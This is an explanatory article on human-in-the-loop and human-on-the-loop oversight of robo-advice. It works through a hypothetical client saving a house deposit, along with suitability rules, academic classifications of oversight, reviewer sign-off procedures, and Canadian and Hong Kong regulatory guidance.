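# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of robo-advice

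## What is robo-advice, and where can a person step in?

Robo-advice is personal investment advice or portfolio management that software provides, based mainly on a client's answers and data. The client fills in an online questionnaire, and the software uses the answers to set a risk level and choose a mix of funds to match. In many services, the software then rebalances the portfolio to maintain that mix. A firm can have a person approve each recommendation before the client sees it (human-in-the-loop), or let the software deliver advice by default while people set its limits, monitor its output and intervene (human-on-the-loop).

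The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's regulator for investment markets, uses "robo-advice" only for systems that clients deal with directly, even if the system provides only part of the service. This definition appears in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022). MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019) also covers similar software that human advisers use, but does not count it as robo-advice.

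The first robo-advice services appeared around 2010 and offered little more than a questionnaire. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) reports that automated services managed about 100 billion US dollars in 2016 and 1 trillion by the time of writing. *Robo Advisors as a Use Case of AI Systems* (Otioma and MacNeil, University of Glasgow, March 2025) gives a figure of 2 trillion, still a small share of the world's managed assets. These are industry estimates from several data providers, so the growth rate is rough.

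### Suitability

Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and capacity to bear losses. Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which the UK took over when it left the EU, sets out the detailed rules. For a transaction to be suitable, the firm needs a reasonable basis for concluding all three of the following: that it meets the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, that she can financially bear the risks, and that she has the experience and knowledge to understand them. The firm must also find out, where relevant, how long she wants to hold the investment and what the money is for. It must not make a recommendation if nothing on offer suits her. The firm remains responsible for suitability when software does the assessment.

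A hypothetical client, aged 34, has £30,000 for a house deposit, which she needs in two years. She says she is comfortable with risk, and the service offers her a portfolio with 80% in shares. The firm behind the service, also hypothetical, issues 2,000 recommendations a working day, of which 40 (2%) are unsuitable, including hers.

The problem is how soon she needs the money, not her willingness to take risk. If share prices fall by 30% and the rest of the portfolio holds its value, her £30,000 becomes £22,800, and she has at most two years to make up £7,200 or buy a cheaper house. The same portfolio might suit a 34-year-old who gave identical answers about risk but was saving for retirement. A person or a rule can catch the mistake only by comparing the 80% held in shares with the date of the purchase.

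### Guidance, advice and discretionary management

In general guidance, a firm explains options without telling a particular person what to do. In a personal recommendation, it advises a specific client to buy, sell or hold something, or not to, and suitability rules apply. In discretionary management, the client agrees to a strategy once and the firm then trades without asking her each time. Suitability rules apply here too, but ESMA accepts less detailed knowledge from the client, who should understand the portfolio's overall risks and, in general terms, the risks of each type of investment in it.

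The UK has recently introduced rules for two kinds of support between guidance and full advice. Since 6 April 2026, firms with permission can offer targeted support, which Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* describes as recommendations for a group of consumers with a shared need. The firm assesses suitability for the group but must not make a suggestion that it knows, or ought to know, may not suit the individual, according to CMS's *Targeted support*, a law firm's summary. On 2 December 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, published rules on limited scope advice, a personal recommendation based on only some of the client's circumstances. The firm can skip the full review of the client's finances but should consider which information is relevant, according to a joint statement by the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service reported in LBC's *Customers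 ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’*. The rules take effect on 2 June 2027 and create no new regulated activity, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*.

| Service | What the firm considers | What the invented client might receive | Who decides on each trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Nothing personal | An article on cash and shares | The client |
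| Targeted support | Features that a group shares | A suggestion for people with large cash savings | The client |
| Limited scope advice | Her circumstances, as far as they bear on one need | A recommendation for the £30,000 | The client |
| Holistic advice | Her finances as a whole | A recommendation that also takes in her pension and debts | The client |
| Discretionary management | Her profile and the strategy she agreed to | A portfolio that the firm buys and adjusts | The firm |

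Software can deliver any of these, but only the last three rows are robo-advice, because the first two involve no full assessment of the individual. Without that assessment, a suggestion that people with large cash savings should invest could be reasonable for the group but wrong for her, and the firm might never know unless she mentioned the house. If the firm gives her limited scope advice, it has no excuse for not knowing when she needs the money, because that date is relevant however narrow the advice is.

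General-purpose chatbots are hard to place in this table. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), 80% of investors aged 18 to 40 with little experience have turned to AI for help with their investments, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they follow such a tool's advice. The FCA has warned technology companies that a product which gives financial advice may need authorisation whatever the company calls itself. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator concedes that the question gets complicated when a language model draws on personal context.

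### From questionnaire to rebalancing

**Questionnaire.** The service asks about age, income, savings, knowledge, goals and attitude to risk. ESMA advises firms to ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk, which is the question that trips up the invented client. Staff can correct a poorly worded question before launch. They can also help her by phone or email while she fills in the form, or contact her when the software flags answers that clash, such as a cautious risk profile with ambitious goals. An on-screen warning could do part of this work without an employee, if somebody has written a check that compares appetite for risk with the purchase date.

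**Risk score.** Bianchi and Brière found that most services measured risk tolerance by self-assessment and that only some estimated the client's capacity for loss. Some used the client's goal to set the time horizon. Others let her name a goal but did not necessarily use it in the allocation, so a client saving for a house deposit could end up with 80% of her money in shares.

Averaging the scores can also cause an error. Suppose the service gives the client 5 out of 5 for comfort with risk, 5 for age, 4 for steady income and 1 for her short horizon. The average is 3.75, and if every score above 3.5 leads to the portfolio with 80% in shares, her short horizon makes no difference. An employee can prevent this error for everyone in her position by capping shares at, say, 20% for money that a client needs within three years, or for her alone by opening her file and lowering the score.

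**Choice of portfolio.** In a 2018 survey of 219 services by Beketov and colleagues, which Bianchi and Brière cite, the commonest method was a form of the optimisation that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, still describe it as the usual starting point. The method weighs expected return against variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. With only shares and cash to choose from, it reduces to

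$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma \sigma^2}$$

where $w$ is the fraction of the money in shares, $\mu$ the expected return on shares, $r$ the return on cash, $\sigma^2$ the variance of share returns and $\gamma$ the client's aversion to risk. If shares should beat cash by 4% a year with a volatility $\sigma$ of 16%, a $\gamma$ of 2 gives 78% in shares and a $\gamma$ of 8 gives 20%. Her two years appear nowhere in the formula. They count only if the firm raises $\gamma$ for short horizons or puts a ceiling on $w$.

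People choose the funds and assumptions that go into such a calculation. In the semi-automated services that Otioma and MacNeil describe, investment professionals may also propose the allocation. A person who looked at this case could replace the portfolio with cash.

**Written recommendation.** Under Article 54, a retail client who receives advice must get a report explaining how it suits her investment term, knowledge, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. This is probably the most convenient document for a human checker, because the client's term and the portfolio's allocation should appear close together, making it easy to see a mismatch such as two years and 80% in shares. If a poor template includes only a statement that the portfolio matches a "growth" profile, the checker has to go back to the questionnaire.

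**Delivery.** A person can stop a recommendation before the client sees it. The firm might hold every recommendation for approval, hold only those that the software flags, or send them all immediately. After delivery, an employee can still contact the client with a correction. If the algorithm is at fault, staff can suspend the service, and ESMA expects firms to have procedures for doing so when an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice.

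**Trade.** A client has to accept advice before the firm buys anything, and that pause gives both of them another chance to notice a mistake. Discretionary management has no such pause unless the firm builds one in. Once the shares are in the client's account, correcting the mistake means selling them at that day's price.

**Rebalancing.** If her shares rise by 25% and the rest stays flat, the £24,000 in shares becomes £30,000 out of £36,000, or 83%, so the software sells £1,200 of shares to get back to 80%. The software has worked as designed, but the portfolio is as unsuitable as it was on the first day, because the software compares her holdings with the target and doesn't change the target. Some services do reduce risk over time.

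Otherwise, the error can be found only by reviewing her circumstances. Article 54 requires firms that provide periodic assessments to carry them out at least once a year. The new UK rules replace the annual requirement with periodic reviews, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026). Because her goal is two years away, an annual review would take place once before she needs the money, but a review every two years would come too late.

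### Rules, learned models and language models

How much a person can achieve at any of these steps depends partly on the software. A rule-based system, such as the formula above, applies instructions that people wrote. The same answers and market assumptions produce the same portfolio, and staff can trace the result to a particular rule and test the system branch by branch. A rule can still be wrong, and it then repeats the same mistake for every client it covers. Clients may not be able to see the rule either. Bianchi and Brière note that services typically did not disclose their exact algorithms, and that recommendations for the same investor profile varied considerably between services.

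Developers fit a machine-learning model to past data instead of writing the rule themselves. The model might use earlier clients' behaviour to estimate how likely a new client is to sell in a downturn. It will normally return the same score for the same data until it is retrained, which can change the score. Because the score depends on many numerical weights, staff can measure which answers affected it most but often cannot explain it as clearly as they could explain the result of a written rule. An unusual client may also get a result that nobody foresaw.

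Language models are the least predictable of the three. They usually generate text with some randomness, so a client who repeats or rephrases a question may get different wording and occasionally different advice. A language model will also give a reason on request, but that reason is itself generated text and may not reflect what led to the recommendation. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that the advice is sound. Under ESMA's guidelines, firms should document test cases and record every change to an algorithm. Passing a test case once proves little about a language model, so testers have to repeat each case many times in varied wording.

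Actual services mix these types. Feng and colleagues describe services in which analytical AI handles optimisation, forecasting and tailoring, while generative AI, which includes language models, handles conversation and explanation. In that design the language model does not pick the portfolio, but it could still tell the invented client that 80% in shares is a cautious choice, and a person who checked only the numbers would miss the error. It is hard to say how many firms let a language model make the recommendation itself. The Paypers cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which 86% of firms use AI, but that figure covers every use, including fraud detection. The FCA expects the software's role to grow. In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), the page for its Mills Review, it foresees AI that recommends actions, initiates transactions and executes decisions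 within agreed parameters.

### Hybrid advice

Many clients want to know that a person is involved, and hybrid advice offers them one by combining software with access to a human adviser. Access differs from sign-off, in which a person must approve an individual recommendation before it is delivered. ESMA wants robo-advice clients to be told the exact extent of human involvement, and whether and how they can ask for a person.

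With access alone, the client usually has to start the conversation, and the invented client has no reason to. She said she was comfortable with risk and got a portfolio to match, so nothing looks wrong to her. Suppose one client in ten contacts an adviser, and clients with unsuitable recommendations do so as often as everyone else. The firm's advisers would then speak to 4 of the day's 40 affected clients, and might miss the problem in some of those calls.

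Some firms look for clients who might need a human adviser instead of waiting for them to ask. The Paypers describe one firm whose chatbot flagged such clients using a live list of signs of vulnerability. This reaches clients who would never have phoned, but only if they show a sign on the list, and a confident 34-year-old with a steady income may show none. A firm can also have a person sign off recommendations without giving clients access to one. A reviewer, who approves, amends or rejects individual recommendations, may pass hundreds without speaking to any clients.

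## What is the difference between in the loop and on the loop?

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, defined both terms in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that repeats the passage, human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system", which the group thought impossible or undesirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation.

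This wording is loose when applied to robo-advice, because a reviewer may be able to intervene but never do so. If a reviewer at the invented firm could open any of its 2,000 daily recommendations but opens none, the firm has arguably put a person in the loop, yet the client with the house deposit is still told to put 80% in shares.

### Gate and switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask instead whether the output depends on the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision (which includes a recommendation) without her contribution. Someone is on the loop if the process always produces a decision by default, but she can prevent, change or override it, or alter the process itself. At a robo-advice firm, an employee is in the loop if a recommendation has to wait for her when she has gone home. If it goes out anyway, she is at most on the loop.

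An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), obscures this difference by placing the two kinds of oversight only one level apart. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, so it doesn't send the advice if the person never responds. At level 6 the computer sends the advice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control into three modes, according to when the person acts. Under synchronous control, a system overseer watches recommendations as the software produces them. She notices the recommendation for the house deposit and replaces the portfolio with cash. She is as necessary to that client as a reviewer would be, because the software would not have recommended cash without her, but the day's other 1,999 recommendations need no action from her.

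Asynchronous control comes too late for this client. The overseer reads the week's log on Friday, finds that people with short horizons hold too many shares, and changes the scoring rule before Monday. A delayed check is not always asynchronous. Baum and Laux class a batch review before release as synchronous "with latency", because the overseer can still stop a recommendation before it takes effect. By their own definition, however, the reviewer is a gate if the batch cannot go out until she has finished checking it. She is a switch only if the batch goes out at a fixed time whether or not she has checked it.

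Under anticipatory control, a person sets limits in advance, such as the 20% cap on shares for short horizons, and nobody has to see the client's case. The overseer judges whether the software's range of possible recommendations is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular recommendation was acceptable. Baum and Laux compare this with a car's emergency braking, which the driver can't correct in time but may be able to adjust for sensitivity beforehand.

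A chatbot that answers clients within seconds leaves a person little time to intervene, much like the brakes, unless the firm delays its answers. A rule-based service applies the cap every time, but a language model may fail to follow a written instruction to stay within it, so the firm would need a fixed check between the model and the client.

### When does a design choice count as control?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people shape every automated system by choosing its design, its data and the question it is supposed to answer. If every such choice counted as control, every robo-advice service would have a person on the loop.

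The expert group's definition of on-the-loop control includes intervention during the design cycle but doesn't say whether anyone must be able to revisit the result. Baum and Laux are stricter. They count a choice made in advance as on-the-loop control only if it applies to a live process, concerns a particular use of the system rather than its behaviour in general, and can be revised once people have seen how the system behaves. They class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design.

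Suppose the firm licenses its scoring software from a vendor who made time horizon a quarter of the score, and neither the vendor nor the firm can now change that weight. The vendor's staff intervened in the design cycle, so if the firm also monitors the service, the arrangement plausibly meets the expert group's definition. Under Baum and Laux's account, the weight doesn't count toward oversight. If the firm saw unsuitable advice going out, it could only override individual recommendations or suspend the service. A 20% cap in a settings file would count, because the firm could edit it.

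A firm that licenses a language model can usually rewrite the model's instructions but not retrain it, so only the instructions give the firm anticipatory control. The stricter test is more useful because it leads to practical questions about who can change a limit and how quickly.

The expert group's definition of on the loop requires monitoring as well as design. Baum and Laux are less strict about monitoring, because they count a person as on the loop if any one of the three modes applies.

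### Hard cases

Baum and Laux classify mandatory approval, veto windows and weekly audits. The table applies their definitions to three cases they do not discuss: approval that lapses, held exceptions and the client's own click.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | The recommendation waits | In the loop |
| 30-minute veto window | It goes out after 30 minutes | On the loop, synchronous |
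| Approval that lapses at 5 p.m. | It goes out at 5 p.m. | On the loop, synchronous |
| Held exceptions | Flagged recommendations wait and the rest go out | In the loop for flagged recommendations only |
| Weekly sampling after delivery | It has already gone out | On the loop, asynchronous |
| Client clicks "accept" | The client has the advice, but the firm buys nothing | Client in the loop for the trade, not for the advice |

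A reviewer who routinely approves advice without reading it is still in the loop, because the classification depends on whether the advice needs her approval before it reaches the client, not on how carefully she reviews it.

On a busy day, a veto window looks similar to an approval gate, but it fails differently when the overseer is away. At 2,000 recommendations over eight hours, the software produces 250 an hour, so about 125 are in a 30-minute window at any moment. If the only overseer takes a 40-minute lunch break, the roughly 42 recommendations produced in the first ten minutes go out before she returns. With a gate, those 42 clients would wait a little longer.

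Lapsing approval is a longer veto window, even if the firm calls it sign-off and its records show thousands of genuine approvals. The reviewer's approval can get advice delivered sooner, but the firm releases unanswered recommendations at 5 p.m. anyway. If it cancelled them instead, the reviewer would be a gate. A manager trying to clear a backlog could therefore turn one arrangement into the other by changing a single setting, perhaps without noticing.

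Held exceptions fit neither definition when the service is considered as a whole. Some recommendations go out without a person acting, so nobody is in the loop for all of them. Others go out only if a person acts, so delivery is not always the default. Baum and Laux deal with such mixtures by dividing the process into parts. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route. In the same way, flagged recommendations need the reviewer's approval, while whoever can revise the flagging rule has anticipatory control over the rest. The rule would hold the invented client's recommendation only if it took the purchase date into account.

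With weekly sampling, it matters which event the check has to precede. Suppose the firm delivers the recommendation on Monday, an employee samples it on Wednesday and the client accepts it on Thursday. The employee is too late to stop the advice but in time to stop the trade. In discretionary management, she would probably be too late for both.

Sampling also depends on somebody using the findings. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed logged conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, an arrangement they class as asynchronous. In three months the course used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. The study was small and outside finance, but a firm that samples every week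 and revises its rules once a quarter would have the same problem, and would take on about 13 weeks of new clients between corrections.

Crootof and colleagues make a point about lifts that also applies to the client's click. The passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but nobody is if the task is only to move between floors on request. A firm could likewise define the process widely enough to call any service that waits for "accept" human-in-the-loop. It could even cite the questionnaire, since there would be no recommendation without the client's answers. It makes more sense to treat her answers as the input and to look for a person at the firm, since the invented client sees nothing wrong with her portfolio.

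### What can the person at the gate do?

A reviewer may have little influence over the content of the advice even when the advice depends on her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the software as a program that can pause and ask a person questions. In this model, a question counts as real only if the answer can change which results are possible, and the power to halt the program does not count.

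Let $x$ be the client's answers, $g(x)$ the software's recommendation and $f$ the reviewer's judgement. In what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, the client receives $g(x)$ or nothing. In endpoint action, the reviewer answers one real question at the end, and the client receives $f(g(x))$, which could be a different portfolio. In involved interaction, the reviewer answers several real questions, and the software calculates between them. For example, the reviewer might say what the money is for, receive a proposed portfolio, say whether the purchase date could move, and receive another proposal.

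A reviewer who can only click "approve" or "reject" is therefore in the loop for Baum and Laux, but Chiodo and colleagues class her role as trivial monitoring, which they match to on-the-loop arrangements where the person can only stop the process. The classifications differ because the first depends on whether the client can get advice without the reviewer, and the second on whether the reviewer can change that advice. An "amend" button would turn her role into endpoint action and let her recommend cash instead. Rejecting advice does have the advantage of taking less skill, since somebody who could not construct a portfolio may still see that 80% in shares does not suit a two-year horizon.

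Chiodo and colleagues believe that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. Their argument is a theoretical one about which problems a machine could solve with a given person's help, and they acknowledge that people do not behave like the idealised helper in the model. They also find that more exchanges make the process easier to explain but make it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

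A reviewer's independence matters as well as the controls she has. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached their judgement without the system from people whose judgement the system has partly formed. One reviewer might read the client's answers and decide what would suit the client before looking at the software's proposal. Another might have worked with the software's risk scores for five years and now think of clients as "3.75s", so the proposal looks normal to her. Both can stop a proposal, but the second is likely to overlook the same problems as the software. The same can happen to a system overseer who has learned from the software what a risky client looks like.

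### What is the person there for?

Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly than Baum and Laux. They include anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, such as an overseer with a veto or a reviewer who approves everything unread. They chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they also criticise it for drawing attention away from the people who design and run the system. They complain that policymakers rarely say what the person is supposed to achieve, and they list nine possible purposes, which the table applies to robo-advice.

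| Purpose | Example in robo-advice |
|---|---|
| Correction | A reviewer moves the house deposit from shares to cash |
| Resilience | An overseer suspends the service when a price feed fails |
| Justification | An adviser gives the client reasons for the portfolio |
| Dignity | A person, and not only a scoring formula, considers the client's case |
| Accountability | A named employee answers for the recommendation |
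| Stand-in | The firm can point to a person as proof that it has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Approval slows down a rush of trades in a falling market |
| "Warm body" | The firm keeps its advisers in work |
| Interface | An adviser helps a client to use the service |

Correction covers several kinds of error. The software may get something wrong, such as reading a client's income as £400,000 instead of £40,000. It may apply a generally reasonable rule to someone whom the rule does not fit, as with the house deposit. Or it may treat groups unfairly, such as by steering women towards lower-return portfolios than men who gave the same answers. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has a fair chance of catching the income and deposit errors, but would hardly ever notice the bias, which shows up only when somebody compares many clients.

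One person can serve several of these purposes, some well and others badly. A reviewer who waits an hour and then approves every recommendation unread provides plenty of friction but no correction. Friction requires a gate, or at least an enforced delay, but a gate cannot help with advice that has already gone out, so resilience requires a switch.

Accountability is the purpose most open to abuse. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A lone reviewer with 2,000 recommendations to check in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Her sign-off would protect the firm more than the client. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this role a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Elish and Hwang.

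### Is sign-off a form of oversight?

Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense is a form of on-the-loop control. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A reviewer whose sign-off is required is, to that extent, part of the process. She may approve advice without thinking, though most people would probably consider sign-off the stronger safeguard because no advice goes out without it.

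On its wording, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a perfunctory click by a person might be enough to avoid it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. A capable person who can stop the system may therefore protect clients better than an inattentive person who must approve each recommendation.

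This disagreement is partly about words. The expert group listed human-in-the-loop among the ways to achieve oversight, and Baum and Laux say they do not aim to interpret the AI Act's terms. A trained reviewer who reads every file and rejects the bad ones is surely monitoring and intervening. On Baum and Laux's account, she holds two roles, and the client's protection comes from her work as an overseer rather than from the rule that the firm must wait for her approval.

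Their comparison is also between a careless reviewer who must approve each recommendation and a competent overseer who can stop one. If both people are equally careful and have equal time, requiring sign-off has an advantage for any single recommendation, because the advice waits when the reviewer is ill but still goes out when the overseer is ill.

Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside finance that partly supports the ordinary view. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the start, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still very high. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal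 data, warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

Sign-off is weakest against a fault that repeats. Suppose all 40 of the firm's daily unsuitable recommendations come from averaging risk scores. A perfect reviewer would have to correct 40 recommendations every day, while someone who looks at the results together and has authority over the rule could fix it once. Baum and Laux allow the same employee to do both jobs, but they warn that a person who helps run a process finds it harder to judge it from outside. They recommend that someone independent of the daily work also review the overall pattern.

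## How does human sign-off before delivery work?

The software drafts a recommendation and holds it in a queue for a human reviewer, who compares it with the client's answers and decides what to do with it. The firm records that decision before delivering the advice. Even if any of these steps goes wrong, the record can still look like a genuine approval.

### Drafting and holding the advice

The software calculates a portfolio, writes the report that explains it and stores both with a status that blocks delivery. The block has to cover every route to the client. If the firm holds back a report on how a client should invest her house deposit, but her app already shows a chart of the portfolio with 80% in shares, she has received the recommendation. A chatbot could also reveal it if she asks what the service will suggest and the language model can read the draft.

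The reviewer opens a file containing the client's answers, the recommendation and the reasons for it. Depending on the software, the reasons may be a written rule and the client's scores, an estimate of which answers mattered most, or an explanation from a language model. Because a language model's explanation is weak evidence, the file should also include the documents the model drew on, such as the funds' factsheets, so that the reviewer can check the explanation against them instead of judging only whether it sounds right.

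It helps to show the reviewer the client's answers before the software's proposal. Before revealing the proposal, the firm could make her enter the largest proportion of shares she would accept. For money that the client needs in two years, the reviewer might enter 20%, and she would then probably notice that the proposed 80% is too high. This step takes a few seconds and protects the independent judgement that Baum and Laux care about.

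### What does the reviewer check?

The table shows six checks on the invented client's file. In this example, the proposed portfolio costs 0.6% a year, a cash fund costs 0.1%, and a language model wrote the report.

| Check | What the reviewer compares | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answers with what the assessment needs | The form never asked about other savings |
| Contradictions | The answers with each other | Nothing: the client likes risk and wants growth |
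| Time horizon | The date of the purchase with the portfolio | Two years, and 80% in shares |
| Capacity for loss | A bad outcome with the purpose of the money | £22,800 may not buy the house |
| Costs | The charges with the likely benefit | £180 a year, against £30 for the cash fund |
| Factual claims | Each statement in the report with its source | The report wrongly states that the portfolio has never lost money over two years |

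The client's answers about risk and growth agree, so the check for contradictions finds none. The mismatch appears only at the next check, which compares those answers with the portfolio.

To assess capacity for loss, the reviewer has to work out how a fall in share prices would affect the client's plans. If a lender wants a 10% deposit, her £30,000 supports a purchase at £300,000. A 30% fall in share prices would cost her £7,200, and the remaining £22,800 would support a purchase at £228,000. If shares beat cash by 4% a year, the £24,000 in shares should earn about £960 a year more than cash, which small extra charges would reduce to £810. Over two years she stands to gain roughly £1,620 on average. Someone who could wait for prices to recover might reasonably risk losing £7,200 for that gain, but this client needs the money by a set date.

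Reviewers spend far more time checking factual claims when a language model writes the report. In a rule-based service, staff can check a template's wording once and then check only that the right numbers go into it. A language model may write new sentences for every client, and any of them could contain a new mistake. Accounting Today's *False info, real problems* describes how staff at the accounting firm Forvis Mazars compare AI-generated content with the source material and professional standards, then assess whether it is complete, accurate and relevant. An investment reviewer could similarly compare a report with a factsheet and the client's answers.

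### Deciding, recording and releasing

The reviewer can approve the recommendation, amend it, reject it or contact the client. Here the reviewer should probably phone the client, because some shares might suit her if she has £100,000 elsewhere or would happily rent for another eight years after a fall in prices. The client says that she has no other savings and that her lease ends in two years, so the reviewer replaces the portfolio with cash.

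If the service offered only portfolios made up largely of shares, the reviewer would have to reject the recommendation instead.

An amendment also makes the written report wrong. The old text describes a growth portfolio, so the software has to produce a new report that explains the cash. If a language model writes the new report, the reviewer must read it as carefully as the original.

The firm then records the client's answers as they stood, the original and amended proposals, the software version, the reviewer's name and her reason. To help someone who reopens the file after a complaint, the reason has to be more specific than "Reviewed, OK", for example "Needs the money in 24 months, date fixed, no other savings, confirmed by phone".

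In Canada, firms must keep records that show how far they complied with the rules, including how they determined suitability. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body for the country's provincial and territorial regulators, conclude in *Applicability of Canadian Securities Laws and the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) that a firm's AI system must therefore be explainable enough for the firm to keep these records.

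Finally, the firm releases exactly what the reviewer approved. If the client changes an answer while her file is in the queue, the file should go back to the reviewer. A firm that uses a language model should send the stored text rather than regenerate the report at delivery, because the new version may differ from the one the reviewer read.

### What makes an approval meaningful?

Crootof and colleagues' conditions for holding a person responsible (power, information, judgement and time) are a good starting list of what a reviewer needs before signing off on advice. She also needs to be able to refuse without being penalised.

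Reviewers need to understand both investments and software. An experienced adviser sees that 80% in shares is wrong for a house deposit, but may not suspect that a language model has made up a fund's track record. A data scientist may suspect the made-up record but miss the unsuitable allocation. The CSA therefore list adequate AI literacy among the things a firm's policies might cover, on top of the proficiency standards that individual advisers must already meet.

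The reviewer needs time to read the file and to speak to the client when something is unclear. A lone reviewer at the invented firm would have 14 seconds, which might not be enough even to read the client's answers.

The information a reviewer needs can be hard to get, because she often learns about the client from the same software she is supposed to check. Shankar S, who responded as an individual to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, makes this objection to several of the board's examples of human oversight. In those examples, the system under oversight or another AI system produces the alert that prompts the human review, the information the reviewer uses, or both. If the reviewer's screen describes the invented client only as "growth investor, 3.75", she can't see the purchase date. She should be able to see the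 client's original answers.

A reviewer has authority only when her refusal takes effect immediately. If she has to persuade a sales manager before she can block a recommendation, the manager decides. A tired reviewer will also lean towards approving if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference.

A daily target can leave reviewers worse off for refusing advice, even in a firm that officially welcomes refusals. Suppose the firm expects 60 files in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes each. The phone call to the invented client takes 25 minutes, about as long as three files, so the reviewer falls behind by doing her job well. The firm could leave the time spent on such calls out of the target. A quota of refusals would be no better than a quota of approvals, because a reviewer who was short of refusals at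 the end of the week might change suitable advice.

Large firms surveyed by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) named meaningful human oversight among their main challenges, according to The Standard's *AI cannot replace human accountability in financial advice*.

### What must a Canadian adviser review?

Canadian regulators adapted an existing rule to online advice. Under the CSA's *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (2015), or Staff Notice 31-342, online portfolio managers remain subject to the ordinary duties. Each firm acts through advising representatives, people registered to give investment advice, who remain responsible for decisions about clients' money. The CSA contrast this with American robo-advisers, which may involve a representative very little or not at all. In *CSA provides guidance for portfolio managers*, Quebec's regulator, the AMF,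 hoped the notice would dispel the idea that Canada permits "advice without a representative".

In most of the services that the CSA describe, software makes a preliminary choice of investor profile and model portfolio. A representative then has to review three things:

- whether the firm has gathered enough information about the client to judge suitability;
- whether the investor profile accurately reflects that information;
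- whether the proposed portfolio actually suits the client.

The recommendation for the invented client should fail on the second or third point. The average in her profile obscures her two-year horizon, and even a representative who accepted the profile would have to ask whether 80% in shares suited her.

A representative must also review every later change to the client's information and consider whether the portfolio is still suitable. The firm should prompt clients to update their details at least once a year, and sooner after an event such as divorce or job loss. These firms provide discretionary management, so the representative approves the portfolio rather than each trade. The firm can keep rebalancing to the approved mix without asking the representative again.

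The notice gives firms a choice about contacting clients. Most had a representative speak or write to every client before completing the questionnaire stage. Others used what the CSA later called the "call-as-needed" model, in which a representative contacts a client only if the answers raise a question. A firm that chooses this model has to show the regulator that it can identify the clients who need a call, and the regulator may restrict the firm to relatively simple products. Even if no one contacts a client, a representative must still review that client's information and portfolio.

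That matters for the invented client, because the software might never prompt a call to her. The CSA want questionnaires to detect inconsistent answers, such as a client reporting low risk tolerance but wanting maximum growth. The invented client's answers would pass that test. The house would probably come up in conversation at a firm that contacts everyone, but at a firm that calls only as needed, her protection depends on a representative noticing the date in the file.

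The CSA also insist that the questionnaire not be a "tick the box" exercise and that a firm have enough representatives as its client base grows. They had approved only uncomplicated portfolios, mostly of exchange-traded funds and low-cost mutual funds, partly because a representative can judge the suitability of such products fairly easily. The same review would probably work less well for a portfolio with borrowed money or complex derivatives.

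The 2015 notice dealt with questionnaires and algorithmic software. The 2024 notice covers AI systems that infer their outputs from data, including machine-learning and language models. It interprets existing law and adds no new duties. A representative may use AI to gather information and assess investments if the firm takes reasonable steps to verify the sources and the representative treats the result as "no more than an input for their own decision-making". The CSA also accept some automatic decisions, such as rebalancing, within narrow limits and if people oversee the system. For client accounts, they want a high degree of explainability and expect the firm to consult them well before launch.

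In December 2024, the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) did not believe that an AI system could replace a representative as the decision-maker and still consistently satisfy the suitability rules. They based this view on the state of the technology at the time and said that it might change. Until it does, a Canadian firm cannot let a language model choose clients' portfolios and have someone review a sample of them afterwards.

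### What does Hong Kong expect for language models?

The SFC's circular on generative AI language models took effect when it was published on 12 November 2024. It applies to SFC-licensed firms when they use language models, whether built in-house or bought, in regulated activities such as advising on securities or managing assets. It does not cover a purely rule-based robo-adviser. If a formula picks the portfolio and a language model explains it to the client, the circular covers the explanation.

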